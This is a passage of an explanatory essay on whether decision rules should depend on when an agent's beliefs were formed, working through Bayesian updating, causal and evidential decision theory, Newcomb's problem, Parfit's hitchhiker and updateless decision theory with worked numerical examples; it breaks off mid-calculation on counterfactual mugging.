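# Timeless and timeful decision rules: should a choice depend on when the agent's beliefs were formed?

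## The question and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. In most versions, the agent should weigh its options by its beliefs. But an agent's beliefs change as it learns, so this advice is incomplete until we specify which moment's beliefs to use.

A fruit grower hears in the morning that hail will hit exactly one of two orchards, hers or her neighbour's, with equal chances. The two agree, without signing anything, that whoever escapes will spend $400 on a crew to rescue the other's fruit, saving the other grower $1,000. The neighbour is an excellent judge of people, and he will keep his side only if he expects that she would keep hers. She cares only about money and has no reputation to protect. In the morning the plan looks good to her because she is equally likely to lose $400 or gain $1,000, an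 average gain of $300. By evening the hail has hit the neighbour's orchard. Paying for the crew would now cost her $400 and bring her nothing, so she would rather break the agreement.

If she had planned a picnic and then seen rain, nobody would tell her to go by the morning's forecast. The orchard case is harder because in the morning she could count on the neighbour's help only if she was someone who would pay in the evening. The question is whether she should act on her morning beliefs, which favour paying, or her evening beliefs, which favour keeping the money.

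*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* compares four ways of fitting earlier and later choices together. A naive agent plans in the morning to pay, but reconsiders in the evening and doesn't. A sophisticated agent, an idea that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz, foresees in the morning that she won't pay, so she doesn't rely on the arrangement. A resolute agent, in Edward McClennen's term, updates her beliefs but still carries out her plan. An updateless agent chooses her whole plan from the standpoint she had before the news. The last two may both pay, but the resolute agent does so out of loyalty to an earlier plan, while the updateless agent does so because of the standpoint from which she evaluates plans. One could also doubt that the pull towards paying belongs to decision theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay about the decision theory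 popular on the forum LessWrong, treats it as a separate consideration, something like "cooperating with your past self".

### Expected utility, beliefs and plans

The grower's $300 is an expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the grower's utilities are in dollars. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the orthodox view that an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility, based on the agent's own probabilities and utilities.

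The usual rule for changing the probabilities is conditionalization, also called Bayesian updating. An agent who learns E, and nothing more, should give any claim S the probability that she previously gave to S on the supposition of E, which is P(S and E) divided by P(E). Suppose a noon radio report places the hail on the neighbour's side, and such reports are right four times in five. Her probability that he is the victim goes from 0.5 to

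(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The 0.5 is her prior and the 0.8 is her posterior. If a telephone call that evening then raises her probability to 1, the 0.8 is her prior with respect to that call. "Prior" therefore means "before some observation", and it refers to a particular date only once the observation is specified.

Weirich points out in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* that an option's expected utility may change when the agent's beliefs and desires do, since it depends on them. Assume for the moment that the neighbour's help still depends on whether she is the kind of person who pays. Then the arrangement is worth $300 to her by her morning beliefs, 0.8 × (−$400) + 0.2 × $1,000 = −$120 by her noon beliefs, and −$400 by her evening beliefs. The formula for expected utility doesn't determine which of these figures she should act on.

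In the morning the grower agreed to a policy, "Pay if the hail hits him, accept his help if it hits me," which covers whatever she might learn. Paying $400 is the action it calls for if the hail hits him. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a policy as a function from observations to actions, and counts memories as part of the observation. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), a policy assigns an action to every possible history of actions and observations, so an agent can plan a whole lifetime at once. Under either definition, writing down a policy does not bind an agent to follow it. The naive grower has a good policy and abandons it. *Sequential Extensions* attributes this sort of time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly anticipates her own later actions.

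To bind herself she needs a precommitment, a step taken now that removes a later option or attaches a penalty to it. She might hand the $400 to a lawyer in the morning with instructions to pay the crew if the hail hits next door. In the pure form Schwarz describes, the agent turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. For an agent who can easily do this, the evening's question hardly arises. The dispute is about an agent who didn't or couldn't precommit.

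### Causal and evidential decision theory

So far the probabilities have been of events such as hail, which no option affects. But options often affect outcomes, and then we have to say what "the probability of an outcome if I do this" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who treats passing an exam as settled, although studying would make it more likely. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study.

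Evidential decision theory (EDT) repairs this with ordinary conditional probabilities. It has the agent weigh each outcome by its probability given that she performs the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S),

where S runs over the possible states of the world and u is utility. The best act is the one that would be the best news. The student should study, because learning that he had studied would raise anyone's estimate of his chances.

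Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. An example from the same entry shows why the two can part: a coin of unknown bias lands heads, which is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss has no influence on the second. On David Lewis's version of CDT, the agent divides her uncertainty among hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on her present acts. Calling such a hypothesis K, she computes

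U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K and A).

The act A appears in the utility but no longer in the probability, so choosing A cannot be evidence about K. The student should still study, but now because studying helps him pass. The two theories agree on most everyday choices.

### Newcomb's problem

They disagree in a problem that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

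| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers average 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Two-boxers average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. EDT uses these conditional probabilities and recommends taking one box. With these prizes, it would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

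The argument for taking both boxes is nevertheless very strong. When the agent chooses, the predictor has already finished, so the opaque box either contains the million or is empty. If it contains the million, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both pays $1,000 and taking only the opaque box pays nothing. Taking both yields $1,000 more in each case, and nothing the agent does now can change what the opaque box contains. A friend who could see inside it and wanted only that the agent leave with as much money as possible would urge taking both boxes whatever she saw, and the agent knows this without asking her.

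The reasoning resembles the student's but doesn't contain his mistake, because studying affects whether he passes, whereas taking the second box doesn't affect a forecast made yesterday. The argument holds under CDT. If q is the agent's probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of q.

One-boxers reply that they end up richer. Causal theorists agree, but say that the problem rewards irrationality. A two-boxer nearly always finds the opaque box empty, so he has a choice between nothing and $1,000, and takes the $1,000. A one-boxer nearly always has a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and takes the smaller sum. Causal theorists therefore object to comparing the two groups' average winnings, because the groups had different opportunities. They would compare what each person took with what that person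 could have taken. They say that even with a perfect predictor, a one-boxer would be sure of $1,000,000 but would have got more by taking both boxes. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

The two sides agree about one case that bears on whether dates matter. Suppose the agent hears about the game before the predictor makes the forecast, and can bind herself. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that she should then commit to one-boxing. CDT supports this, because a commitment made at that point causes the predictor to fill the box. After the forecast, if she has made no commitment, CDT recommends taking both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a causal theorist can accept this because the two evaluations concern different acts. Cultivating a disposition to one-box was rational, and two-boxing is rational for someone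 who failed to cultivate it. Still, CDT's advice about the boxes has changed since before the forecast, though the agent has learned nothing about what is inside them.

### Timeful and timeless rules

These examples involve two dates. The belief date is the time of the beliefs that a rule uses to compute expected utility. The intervention date is the time from which a rule treats things as open to the agent's influence, holding everything earlier fixed. For CDT as usually stated, both dates are the moment of choice. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment calls the facts that the agent's decision does not causally affect "the unaffected facts". The intervention date roughly marks where these facts end. EDT has a belief date but no intervention date, because it holds nothing fixed on causal grounds.

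In Newcomb's problem, moving the belief date alone changes nothing, because the agent's beliefs about the opaque box stay the same between the forecast and the choice. Moving the intervention date to just before the forecast does change the result, because her choice can then influence the forecast. A causal calculation then gives $990,000 for taking only the opaque box and $11,000 for taking both, the same figures as EDT.

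The grower's case needs both dates. The morning dates fall before her neighbour has assessed her, and the evening dates fall after the telephone call. She is assumed to reason causally.

| Belief date | Intervention date | Paying compared with not paying |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Morning | $300 better |
| Morning | Evening | $200 worse |
| Evening | Morning | $400 worse |
| Evening | Evening | $400 worse |

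In the second row, she uses her morning beliefs but treats the neighbour's judgement of her as already settled. Paying therefore cannot win his help, and it costs her $400 in the half of the cases where the hail hits him. To justify the plan, a causal reasoner must both return to her earlier beliefs and treat the neighbour's judgement as something she can still influence. An evidential reasoner needs only the earlier beliefs, because she already treats his judgement as varying with her policy.

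A decision rule is timeful if its advice depends on a particular date in the agent's history, such as when the agent held some belief or when somebody wrote the agent. A rule is timeless if it refers to no such date. "Maximize expected utility by your present beliefs" is timeless because "present" means whenever the agent is choosing. "Maximize expected utility by the beliefs you had at eight this morning" is timeful.

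A timeless rule must give the same advice to two agents who now have the same beliefs, aims and options but came to them by different routes, while a timeful rule may advise them differently. Ordinary CDT and EDT are timeless by this test. As Demski observes in *Coherent Care*, their recommendations depend only on the agent's present state of mind and available actions, whereas updateless decision theory (UDT), which goes by the beliefs held before any observation, also needs a prior from somewhere. UDT is therefore timeful if its prior consists of beliefs that the agent once had. If the prior is instead a fixed probability function that nobody ever held, UDT's advice does not depend on when the agent's beliefs were formed.

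"Timeful" has no settled definition in the literature. The usual terms are "updateful", which Demski and his co-authors apply to CDT and EDT, and "Son of CDT", the agent that a CDT agent would turn itself into if it could rewrite its own decision rule. According to a comment under *Can you control the past*, that agent one-boxes only when the predictor bases the forecast on the agent as it was after the rewriting, so its rule refers to a date. "Updateful" and "timeful" are not synonyms. In the central cases only one of them applies, since CDT is updateful but timeless and UDT with a once-held prior is updateless but timeful.

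"Timeless" is the more confusing word because it already has other uses. *Timeless Decision Theory* is AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's theory, which identifies an agent's decision with the abstract computation behind it. Some writers extend the label to a whole family of theories that includes UDT. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* uses it this way, and readers commenting on that post disagree about what the word refers to. One of them explains that these theories calculate what an agent "at the start of time" would have precommitted to doing. By the definition used here, such a rule would be timeful, since the start of time is a date. Monetary economists also use the term "timeless perspective" for a way of choosing a central bank's policy rule that gives no special treatment to the day on which the bank adopts it.

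## When the date of the beliefs makes no difference, and when it does

In most decisions, the agent's earlier and later beliefs lead to the same choice, so there is no need to settle which she should act on. A little algebra shows why, and also what is unusual about the orchard agreement.

### Planning in the morning and deciding at noon

Suppose the grower has no agreement with her neighbour, but can cover her own trees with nets. Netting costs $300 and saves her $1,000 if the hail hits her orchard. In the morning both orchards are equally at risk. At noon a radio report predicts which one the hail will hit, and such reports are right four times in five. She hears the report before deciding whether to use the nets.

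If the radio names her orchard, her probability of hail there rises to 0.8, and netting is worth 0.8 × $1,000 − $300 = $500. If it names her neighbour's, her probability falls to 0.2, and netting is worth 0.2 × $1,000 − $300 = −$100. By her noon beliefs, she should net after the first report but not after the second.

She could instead have chosen a policy in the morning. She had four to choose from, and each report had a probability of one half.

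| Policy | If the radio names her orchard | If it names his | Value in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always net | $500 | −$100 | $200 |
| Net only if it names hers | $500 | $0 | $250 |
| Net only if it names his | $0 | −$100 | −$50 |
| Never net | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The best policy contains exactly the instructions that she would have given herself at noon. To see why, write π for a policy, π(o) for the action it assigns to observation o, and s for a state of the world, such as hail on her orchard. The policy's expected utility by her morning beliefs is

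EU(π) = Σ P(s and o) × u(π(o), s),

summed over all states and observations. Since P(s and o) equals P(o) × P(s | o), we can group the terms by observation:

EU(π) = Σ P(o) × [ Σ P(s | o) × u(π(o), s) ],

where the outer sum runs over observations and the inner one over states. The expression in square brackets is the expected utility of the action π(o) by the beliefs she will have after observing o. It contains no other part of the policy, so what she would do if the radio named her orchard cannot affect the bracket for the other report. She therefore gets the best total by making each bracket as large as possible separately, which is what she does anyway if she waits until noon. The factor P(o) doesn't disturb this, because it multiplies every action available after o by the same positive number. (If P(o) is zero, the morning calculation is indifferent to what she does after o, and conditionalization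 would have her divide by zero.)

The grower's morning beliefs include a view about how reliable the radio is, so they favour acting on its report rather than netting regardless. Without a report she would net, for an expected gain of $200. *Conservative Updating* (Kovach, 2021) models people who give their earlier beliefs too much weight. Their new probability is a weighted average of the prior and the Bayesian posterior. With equal weights, a grower who hears her neighbour's orchard named moves only to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. Netting then looks $50 better than not netting, so she nets after either report. By her own morning beliefs, that is $50 worse than the best policy.

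### Ghirardato's theorem

The algebra shows that if an agent revises her beliefs by conditionalization, her plans and later choices agree. One can also argue in the other direction and ask what her preferences must be like for conditionalization to be the right way to revise her beliefs. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, formally proved the connection in a framework that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, in which we derive both the agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences.

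In this framework, an act is a function from states to consequences. "Net only if the radio names hers" is an act, because what the grower ends up with depends on where the hail falls and what the radio reports. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which the radio names her neighbour's orchard. For each event, the agent would have certain preferences among acts after learning that it had occurred. Assume that in each case these preferences fit expected utility with some probabilities and some utilities. So far, nothing connects the agent's probabilities before she learns of an event with her probabilities afterwards. Kovach states two further conditions that connect them, as follows.

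Dynamic consistency is a condition on two acts, f and g, and an event A. The mixed act gives the consequences of f if A occurs and those of g if it doesn't. If the agent beforehand likes the mixed act at least as much as g, then after learning A she must like f at least as much as g. In the grower's case, A is the event that the radio names her neighbour's orchard, f is never netting, and g is always netting. The mixed act is "net only if it names hers", and in the morning she prefers it to always netting, by $250 to $200. So she must not want the nets once the radio names his orchard. The conservative grower does want them, so she violates the condition.

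Consequentialism requires the agent to be indifferent between f and g after learning A if they have the same consequences in every state where A occurs. Once the grower hears the radio name her neighbour's orchard, she should no longer care what she would have done or gained if it had named hers. Galanis describes this as independence from "past actions, foregone payoffs or unrealized events". The condition has little to do with the moral theory of the same name.

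Within conditional expected utility, consequentialism and dynamic consistency hold together exactly when the agent updates by Bayes' rule and her utilities stay the same. Consequentialism removes every state that the news has ruled out from the calculation. Dynamic consistency then requires the remaining states to keep their relative weights. If one gained weight relative to another, she would plan in the morning to accept some bet between them and then refuse it at noon. The only way to keep these ratios and have the probabilities add up to one is to divide each remaining state's probability by P(A), as conditionalization does.

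Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. They add that economists usually take it for granted by treating a problem spread over time as equivalent to a single choice of plan at the start. The theorem justifies updating only for somebody who accepts both requirements, and only when the options are acts in the defined sense. This means that the state and the act determine the consequence, and the probabilities of the states don't depend on which act the agent is considering.

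Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, titled a 2009 post *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?* The theorem gives a reason to update. It leaves open whether there are reasons not to update when its restriction to acts fails, as it can in problems involving predictors. According to *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Savage's model presupposes a known probability distribution over outcomes for each action. When some hidden fact influences both the agent's action and the outcome, as in Newcomb's problem, the model cannot supply that distribution, so one must first decide whether to calculate it as EDT does or as CDT does.

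### What a predictor changes

In the agreement between the growers, without nets or radio, the two terms of the sum are half of −$400 and half of $1,000 if her policy is to pay. If it isn't, both terms are zero.

The sum still has one term per observation, but the terms are no longer separate. Her $1,000 in the second case depends on what she would have done in the first, because the neighbour helps only if he expects that she would pay. In the algebra, u(π(o), s) has become u(π, s). Every bracket now contains the whole policy, so maximizing the brackets one at a time no longer maximizes the total. Refusing to pay improves the first term by $400 but worsens the second by $1,000. In the evening, when she knows where the hail fell, she correctly calculates the first term but leaves out the second, which justified the plan.

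Parfit's hitchhiker is a better-known case in which a predictor has a similar effect. The philosopher Derek Parfit told the original story in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A motorist has broken down in the desert, and a stranger stops. She has no money with her but promises to reward him once they reach town. The stranger is good at judging people and will drive her there only if he thinks she'll pay. She cares about her survival and her money, and nobody would ever find out if she broke her promise.

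Say that the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her, that the reward is $1,000, and that the driver is right about people 99% of the time. Being left behind counts as zero. By her beliefs in the desert, the two policies are worth

paying: 0.99 × $999,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $989,010;

refusing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000.

Paying is better if the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time. But once the agent is in town, she has $999,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she prefers to refuse.

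In the netting example, the probability of each report was the same under every policy, so it did not affect the ranking. Here, the probability of arriving in town is 0.99 under one policy and 0.01 under the other, and this difference is the only reason to pay. Once the agent arrives and updates, both probabilities become 1, so the calculation no longer includes the difference that made the promise worth keeping.

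Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem, but here both advise the hitchhiker to refuse to pay once she is in town. While still in the desert, an evidential reasoner would treat her paying later as evidence that the driver will give her the ride. In town she already knows that he did, so paying gives her no further evidence of it. She can justify paying only by going back to her earlier beliefs.

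None of this refutes Ghirardato's theorem. We can fit the hitchhiker problem into his framework by treating the driver's forecast as the state and giving it a fixed probability. Refusing then yields $1,000,000 if the driver expects payment and nothing if he doesn't, while paying yields $999,000 or nothing. Refusing is at least as good in both states, so she should refuse whether she judges from the desert or from the town. But this description omits the fact that the driver's forecast depends on what she would do. Once we include that, an agent who wants her later choices to match the best plan has to consider something other than the remaining consequences. Updateless agents do so, and *Updateless Decision Theory* describes them as making the decision they would have liked to commit to beforehand. They also pay in counterfactual mugging, a coin-toss problem with much the same structure as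 the orchard agreement.

### Other reasons why people abandon their plans

Many people abandon plans when no predictor is involved. Shefrin (2025) describes two familiar patterns: repeatedly putting off a task, and dropping an earlier resolution about which risks to accept. Neither pattern is a conflict between prior and posterior like the hitchhiker's, although both can look like one from the outside.

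Procrastination involves changing tastes. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, opens with Odysseus asking his crew to bind him and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz wanted to explain spendthrift behaviour, thrift, and why people pay to restrict their own future conduct. Suppose that a man gives full weight to what happens today and half weight to anything later. On Monday he considers a chore that will take 60 units of effort on Friday and bring 100 units of benefit on Saturday. He halves both because they are in the future, so the chore is worth −30 + 50 = 20 to him. On Friday he halves only the benefit, so the chore is worth −60 + 50 = −10 and he puts it off. He has learned nothing new about the chore, but his utilities have changed. The algebra above therefore doesn't apply to him, because it used the same u in the morning and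 at noon. Siniscalchi (2011) makes the corresponding assumption explicit when he writes that Bayesian updating ensures dynamic consistency so long as the individual's risk preferences don't change. The hitchhiker satisfies this assumption because she values life and money in town just as she did in the desert.

The resolutions about risk raise a different question of whether the agent maximizes expected utility. Imagine a woman who values a gamble at its average payoff, plus a bonus of $500 if the payoff is certain. She holds a ticket with a 25% chance of reaching a final, where she can take $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000. Planning ahead, she sees a 25% chance of $3,000, worth $750, and a 20% chance of $4,000, worth $800, so she plans to gamble. In the final, the sure $3,000 is worth $3,500 to her and the gamble only $3,200, so she takes the sure money. An expected utility maximizer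 couldn't reverse like this, because the chance of reaching the final multiplies the expected utility of both options equally.

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond argued from such cases that an agent must satisfy the independence axiom, the central axiom of expected utility theory, if her choices at every point depend only on the consequences still available and are consistent however the same problem is spread over time. Mark Machina replied the following year that this begs the question against agents with other attitudes to risk. Such an agent can reject consequentialism and stay dynamically consistent by treating the risk she has already run as part of what she is choosing. Even in the final, she can see the $3,000 as the prize in a gamble she might have lost, give it no bonus for certainty, and gamble as planned.

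Machina's agent and an updateless agent both reject consequentialism, but for different reasons. Machina's agent cares about branches she didn't reach because of how she feels about risk, and would do so even if nobody had predicted her choice. The updateless hitchhiker maximizes ordinary expected utility and cares about the other branch because a driver responded to her policy. People don't reliably satisfy either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. Kovach cites an experiment by Dominiak and colleagues in which subjects bet without knowing the odds. Those who disliked unknown odds violated these conditions more often, but some who were indifferent to unknown odds violated them too.

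A causal reasoner may not stick to her best plan even if her beliefs and tastes stay fixed and she maximizes expected utility. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* shows this with a more puzzling case, taken from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The agent faces a small Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque one contains $100 if the predictor expected her to take one box. Before she sees the contents, she must also bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

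| Her two choices | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, she trusts the predictor and bets "right". Yet whatever the predictor expected, each row with that bet is worse than some row with the opposite bet. The first row is worse than the fourth, and the third is worse than the second. If she had used causal reasoning to choose a whole row at once, she would not have chosen one with the bet "right".

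Schwarz emphasizes that the agent learns nothing relevant between the two choices, so using older beliefs would not help. Her control is different, because someone who selects a row controls both choices together, whereas the actual agent controls one at a time. He infers that we shouldn't expect plans and later choices to agree in general, even for an agent who has stable desires, conditionalizes, and knows that she will choose rationally. This is a reasonable defence of CDT in this example, and it means that a mismatch between a plan and a later choice is not by itself evidence that the agent should have used her earlier beliefs.

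### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Suppose that the hitchhiker has no way to bind herself, so that everything depends on how she relates her plans to her later choices.

The naive chooser sincerely promises in the desert to pay. In town she reconsiders, sees that paying would cost her $1,000 and bring her nothing, and keeps the money. A driver who decides by predicting whether she will pay will usually foresee this and drive on, even though her promise was sincere.

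The sophisticated chooser does what Strotz called consistent planning, and picks the best plan among those she will actually follow. She finds these plans by backward induction, solving the last choice first and working back to the present. *Sequential Extensions* builds this into its versions of both EDT and CDT, which accept a policy only if every action in it is best at the time she takes it. The hitchhiker starts with the choice in town and finds that she will refuse to pay. She therefore can't choose the plan "get the ride and then pay", and the only plan left is to refuse and probably stay in the desert. Foreseeing that she would break her promise doesn't prevent her from breaking it. A device that forced her to pay would raise her expected payoff from $10,000 to $989,010, so she would pay up to $979,010 for it. Reflective consistency concerns whether she would also rewrite her own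 decision rule if she could.

Once in town, McClennen's resolute chooser knows that the driver can no longer leave her behind, but she pays anyway because that was her plan. A driver who is a good judge of people will expect this and take her along.

The ranking of the three depends on what the driver can detect. In Parfit's version, the motorist cannot lie convincingly, and the driver relies on that. Suppose a second driver can tell with 99% reliability whether the motorist means her promise, but knows nothing about whether she will keep it.

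| Chooser | Driver forecasts what she will do | Driver judges whether she means it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | $10,000 | $990,000 |
| Sophisticated | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Resolute | $989,010 | $989,010 |

With the second driver, the naive chooser does best. She means her promise when she makes it, gets the ride, and then breaks the promise. The sophisticated chooser knows she would break the promise, so she can't make it sincerely and doesn't get the ride. Self-knowledge therefore doesn't always help, and resolve has the advantage only when the driver responds to what the chooser will actually do.

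Naive and sophisticated choosers both evaluate their options by their present beliefs, so their rules are timeless. The resolute chooser's rule is timeful, since what she should do in town depends on what she planned earlier. If the driver finds the motorist unconscious, the driver has to judge whether she would pay after waking up in town. A resolute chooser who has never considered such a situation has no plan to carry out, and a driver who understands this will leave her. An updateless chooser would pay even without a plan, because she follows the policy that scores best by the beliefs she held before she woke up.

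## Choosing by the beliefs held before an observation

Wei Dai set out the first version of the updateless chooser's rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009).

### Dai's proposal

Dai describes the agent as a computer program, S, which receives an input X containing all the agent's memories and sensory data and has to return an output. To choose, the agent considers what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of another output, Z. Any larger program that runs S on X would continue from Y instead of Z, and so would one containing a different procedure that always gives the same outputs as S.

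Dai then treats the physical world as one of these larger programs. A world that contains a good predictor runs S, or something equivalent, at least twice, once when the predictor works out what the agent would do and again when the agent does it. The output for X affects both the action and the earlier prediction.

The agent may be unsure which program its world is. In the simplest case, it assigns a probability to each candidate program and a utility to each way that program could run. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility across all candidates.

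The agent never updates these probabilities on X, so it never rules out the worlds in which nobody receives X. A world that never runs S on X usually turns out the same whichever output the agent chooses, so the agent can ignore it. The exception is a world in which the agent doesn't receive X but somebody works out what it would have done with X. Conditionalization removes that world from the calculation, while Dai's rule keeps it.

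Where there are no such worlds, the rule reproduces ordinary learning. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls, drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes out, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply. The agent chooses the forecasts with the highest average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out. The best forecast is always the share of red balls among those still in the urn, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two red balls. A Bayesian would state the same numbers, just as the grower's best morning policy for the nets matched her choices at noon.

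Dai left two large problems open. The agent can't run all these programs, so it needs a way to estimate what depends on its output. Dai assumes it has one and calls this ability "mathematical intuition". The agent also has to translate its preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. The examples below avoid both problems by stipulating what the predictor does and what the agent wants.

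### One action at a time, or the whole policy

Demski and colleagues write Dai's original rule, which people now call UDT 1.0, as

π\*(o) = argmax E_p(u | π\*(o) = a),

where argmax picks out the action a, among those available after observation o, that makes the expression largest. The utility is u, the prior is p, and E_p is the expected value by that prior. π\* stands for the agent's own policy, whatever it turns out to be.

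The condition π\*(o) = a means "on observing o, I do a", without implying that the agent has observed o. An evidential agent who had updated on o would instead calculate E_p(u | o and a), which favours refusing to pay once the hitchhiker is in town. UDT 1.0 conditions only on her paying if she reaches town, so it gives the expected utilities she had in the desert, which favour paying.

In 2010, Dai noticed that this rule can fail when an agent has to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a red button and a green one. An experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second try, and asks it to choose again. The agent receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise, and it knows these terms throughout.

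Suppose the agent's prior probability of pressing red on the first try is 0.8, whatever it does on the second. On the second try, green is then worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red. If it has similar expectations about the second try, it presses red on the first for the same reason and ends up with $5. Its expectations were correct, and changing only one of the two choices would have left it with nothing. When the agent expects the other choice to be independent of this one, UDT 1.0 recommends green only if the other choice has more than a one-in-three chance of being green.

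Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π\* = argmax E_p(u | π\* = π),

where argmax now ranges over policies π. Pressing green on both tries is worth $10, pressing red on both is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so the agent presses green. Its expectations about its other choice no longer matter, because the policy settles both choices.

UDT 1.0 would also have succeeded if the agent had been unable to tell the tries apart, because they would have counted as the same observation and one choice of action would have covered both. It would have succeeded, too, if the agent's prior had made its two choices almost certain to match, since pressing green on one try would then have implied pressing green on the other.

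Both versions use the same prior, and so beliefs from the same date, but they differ in how much the agent takes itself to be choosing. Similarly, Schwarz's bettor would have avoided a bad combination if she had chosen both of her steps together.

Choosing actions for all possible observations at once takes much more computation. With two actions for each of twenty observations, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 policies to compare. An agent using UDT 1.0 compares only two actions, after the observation arrives. Demski and colleagues think it infeasible to build a powerful agent that settles its whole policy in one big calculation. They therefore find UDT 1.0 more promising for studying whether an updateless agent would want to rewrite itself.

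### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known test case for these rules is counterfactual mugging. It comes from a 2009 post by Vladimir Nesov, whom Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits as co-inventor of the approach. A perfect predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives it $100 if so. The agent knows all this when the coin lands heads and Omega asks for the money.

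Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads, paying costs $10 and brings no reward. As with the hitchhiker in town, CDT and EDT both advise refusing, because the agent already knows how the coin landed. UDT uses the prior, in which heads and tails still have a probability of one half each, and advises paying. The two versions agree here because only one observation calls for a decision.

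Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega predicts the agent's choice correctly with probability r, whichever policy the agent has, then before the observation paying has an expected value of $50r − $5 and refusing has an expected value of $50 − $50r, so paying is better when r exceeds 55%. In Dai's version, where the agent gives up $100 for a chance at $10,000, paying is better when r exceeds 50.5%.

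The hitchhiker at least gets something for her $1,000, since people who would refuse to pay rarely reach town. An agent who pays Omega knows that it will get nothing in return, because all the benefit comes in the case where the coin lands the other way. Demski and colleagues suggest thinking of UDT as utilitarianism applied to one's possible selves. The self who sees heads gives up $10 so that the self who sees tails can have $100. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a good reason for the self who sees heads to pay.

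Arbital describes the difference in terms of which problems are fair tests of a theory. For an updateful version of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent does given the inputs it received. For an updateless theory, a problem is still fair if the payoff also depends on what the agent would have done given other inputs.

This also matters in bargaining. According to Arbital, updateless agents refuse bad offers in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum and neither player gets anything if the responder rejects the split. Suppose the sum is $10, and the proposer can predict the responder and offers the fewest whole dollars she would accept. A responder who considers only the offer in front of her would accept $1, since it is better than nothing, so she gets $1. A responder whose policy is to reject anything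 below $4 gets $4. If she is offered $1 anyway, she loses $1 by rejecting it, but she follows the policy because it earns her more with proposers who can foresee it.

Threats work in much the same way. Demski and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, which deters an attacker only if he expects the other side to retaliate. Once attacked, an agent that follows CDT or EDT won't retaliate if doing so would leave it worse off, so it can't make the threat credible to an attacker who knows it follows either theory.

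### What the predictor holds fixed

An updateless agent can use evidence, although counterfactual mugging can give the impression that it ignores it. Demski and colleagues show this with a version in which Omega's coin is biased, with every bias equally likely, and Omega lets the agent watch some sample flips before the toss that counts. How the agent should respond to the sample flips depends on how Omega works out, after tails, whether the agent would have paid.

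Suppose first that Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing the very sample that it saw. Let h be the probability of heads given that sample. Paying is then worth

−$10 × h + $100 × (1 − h) = $100 − $110 × h,

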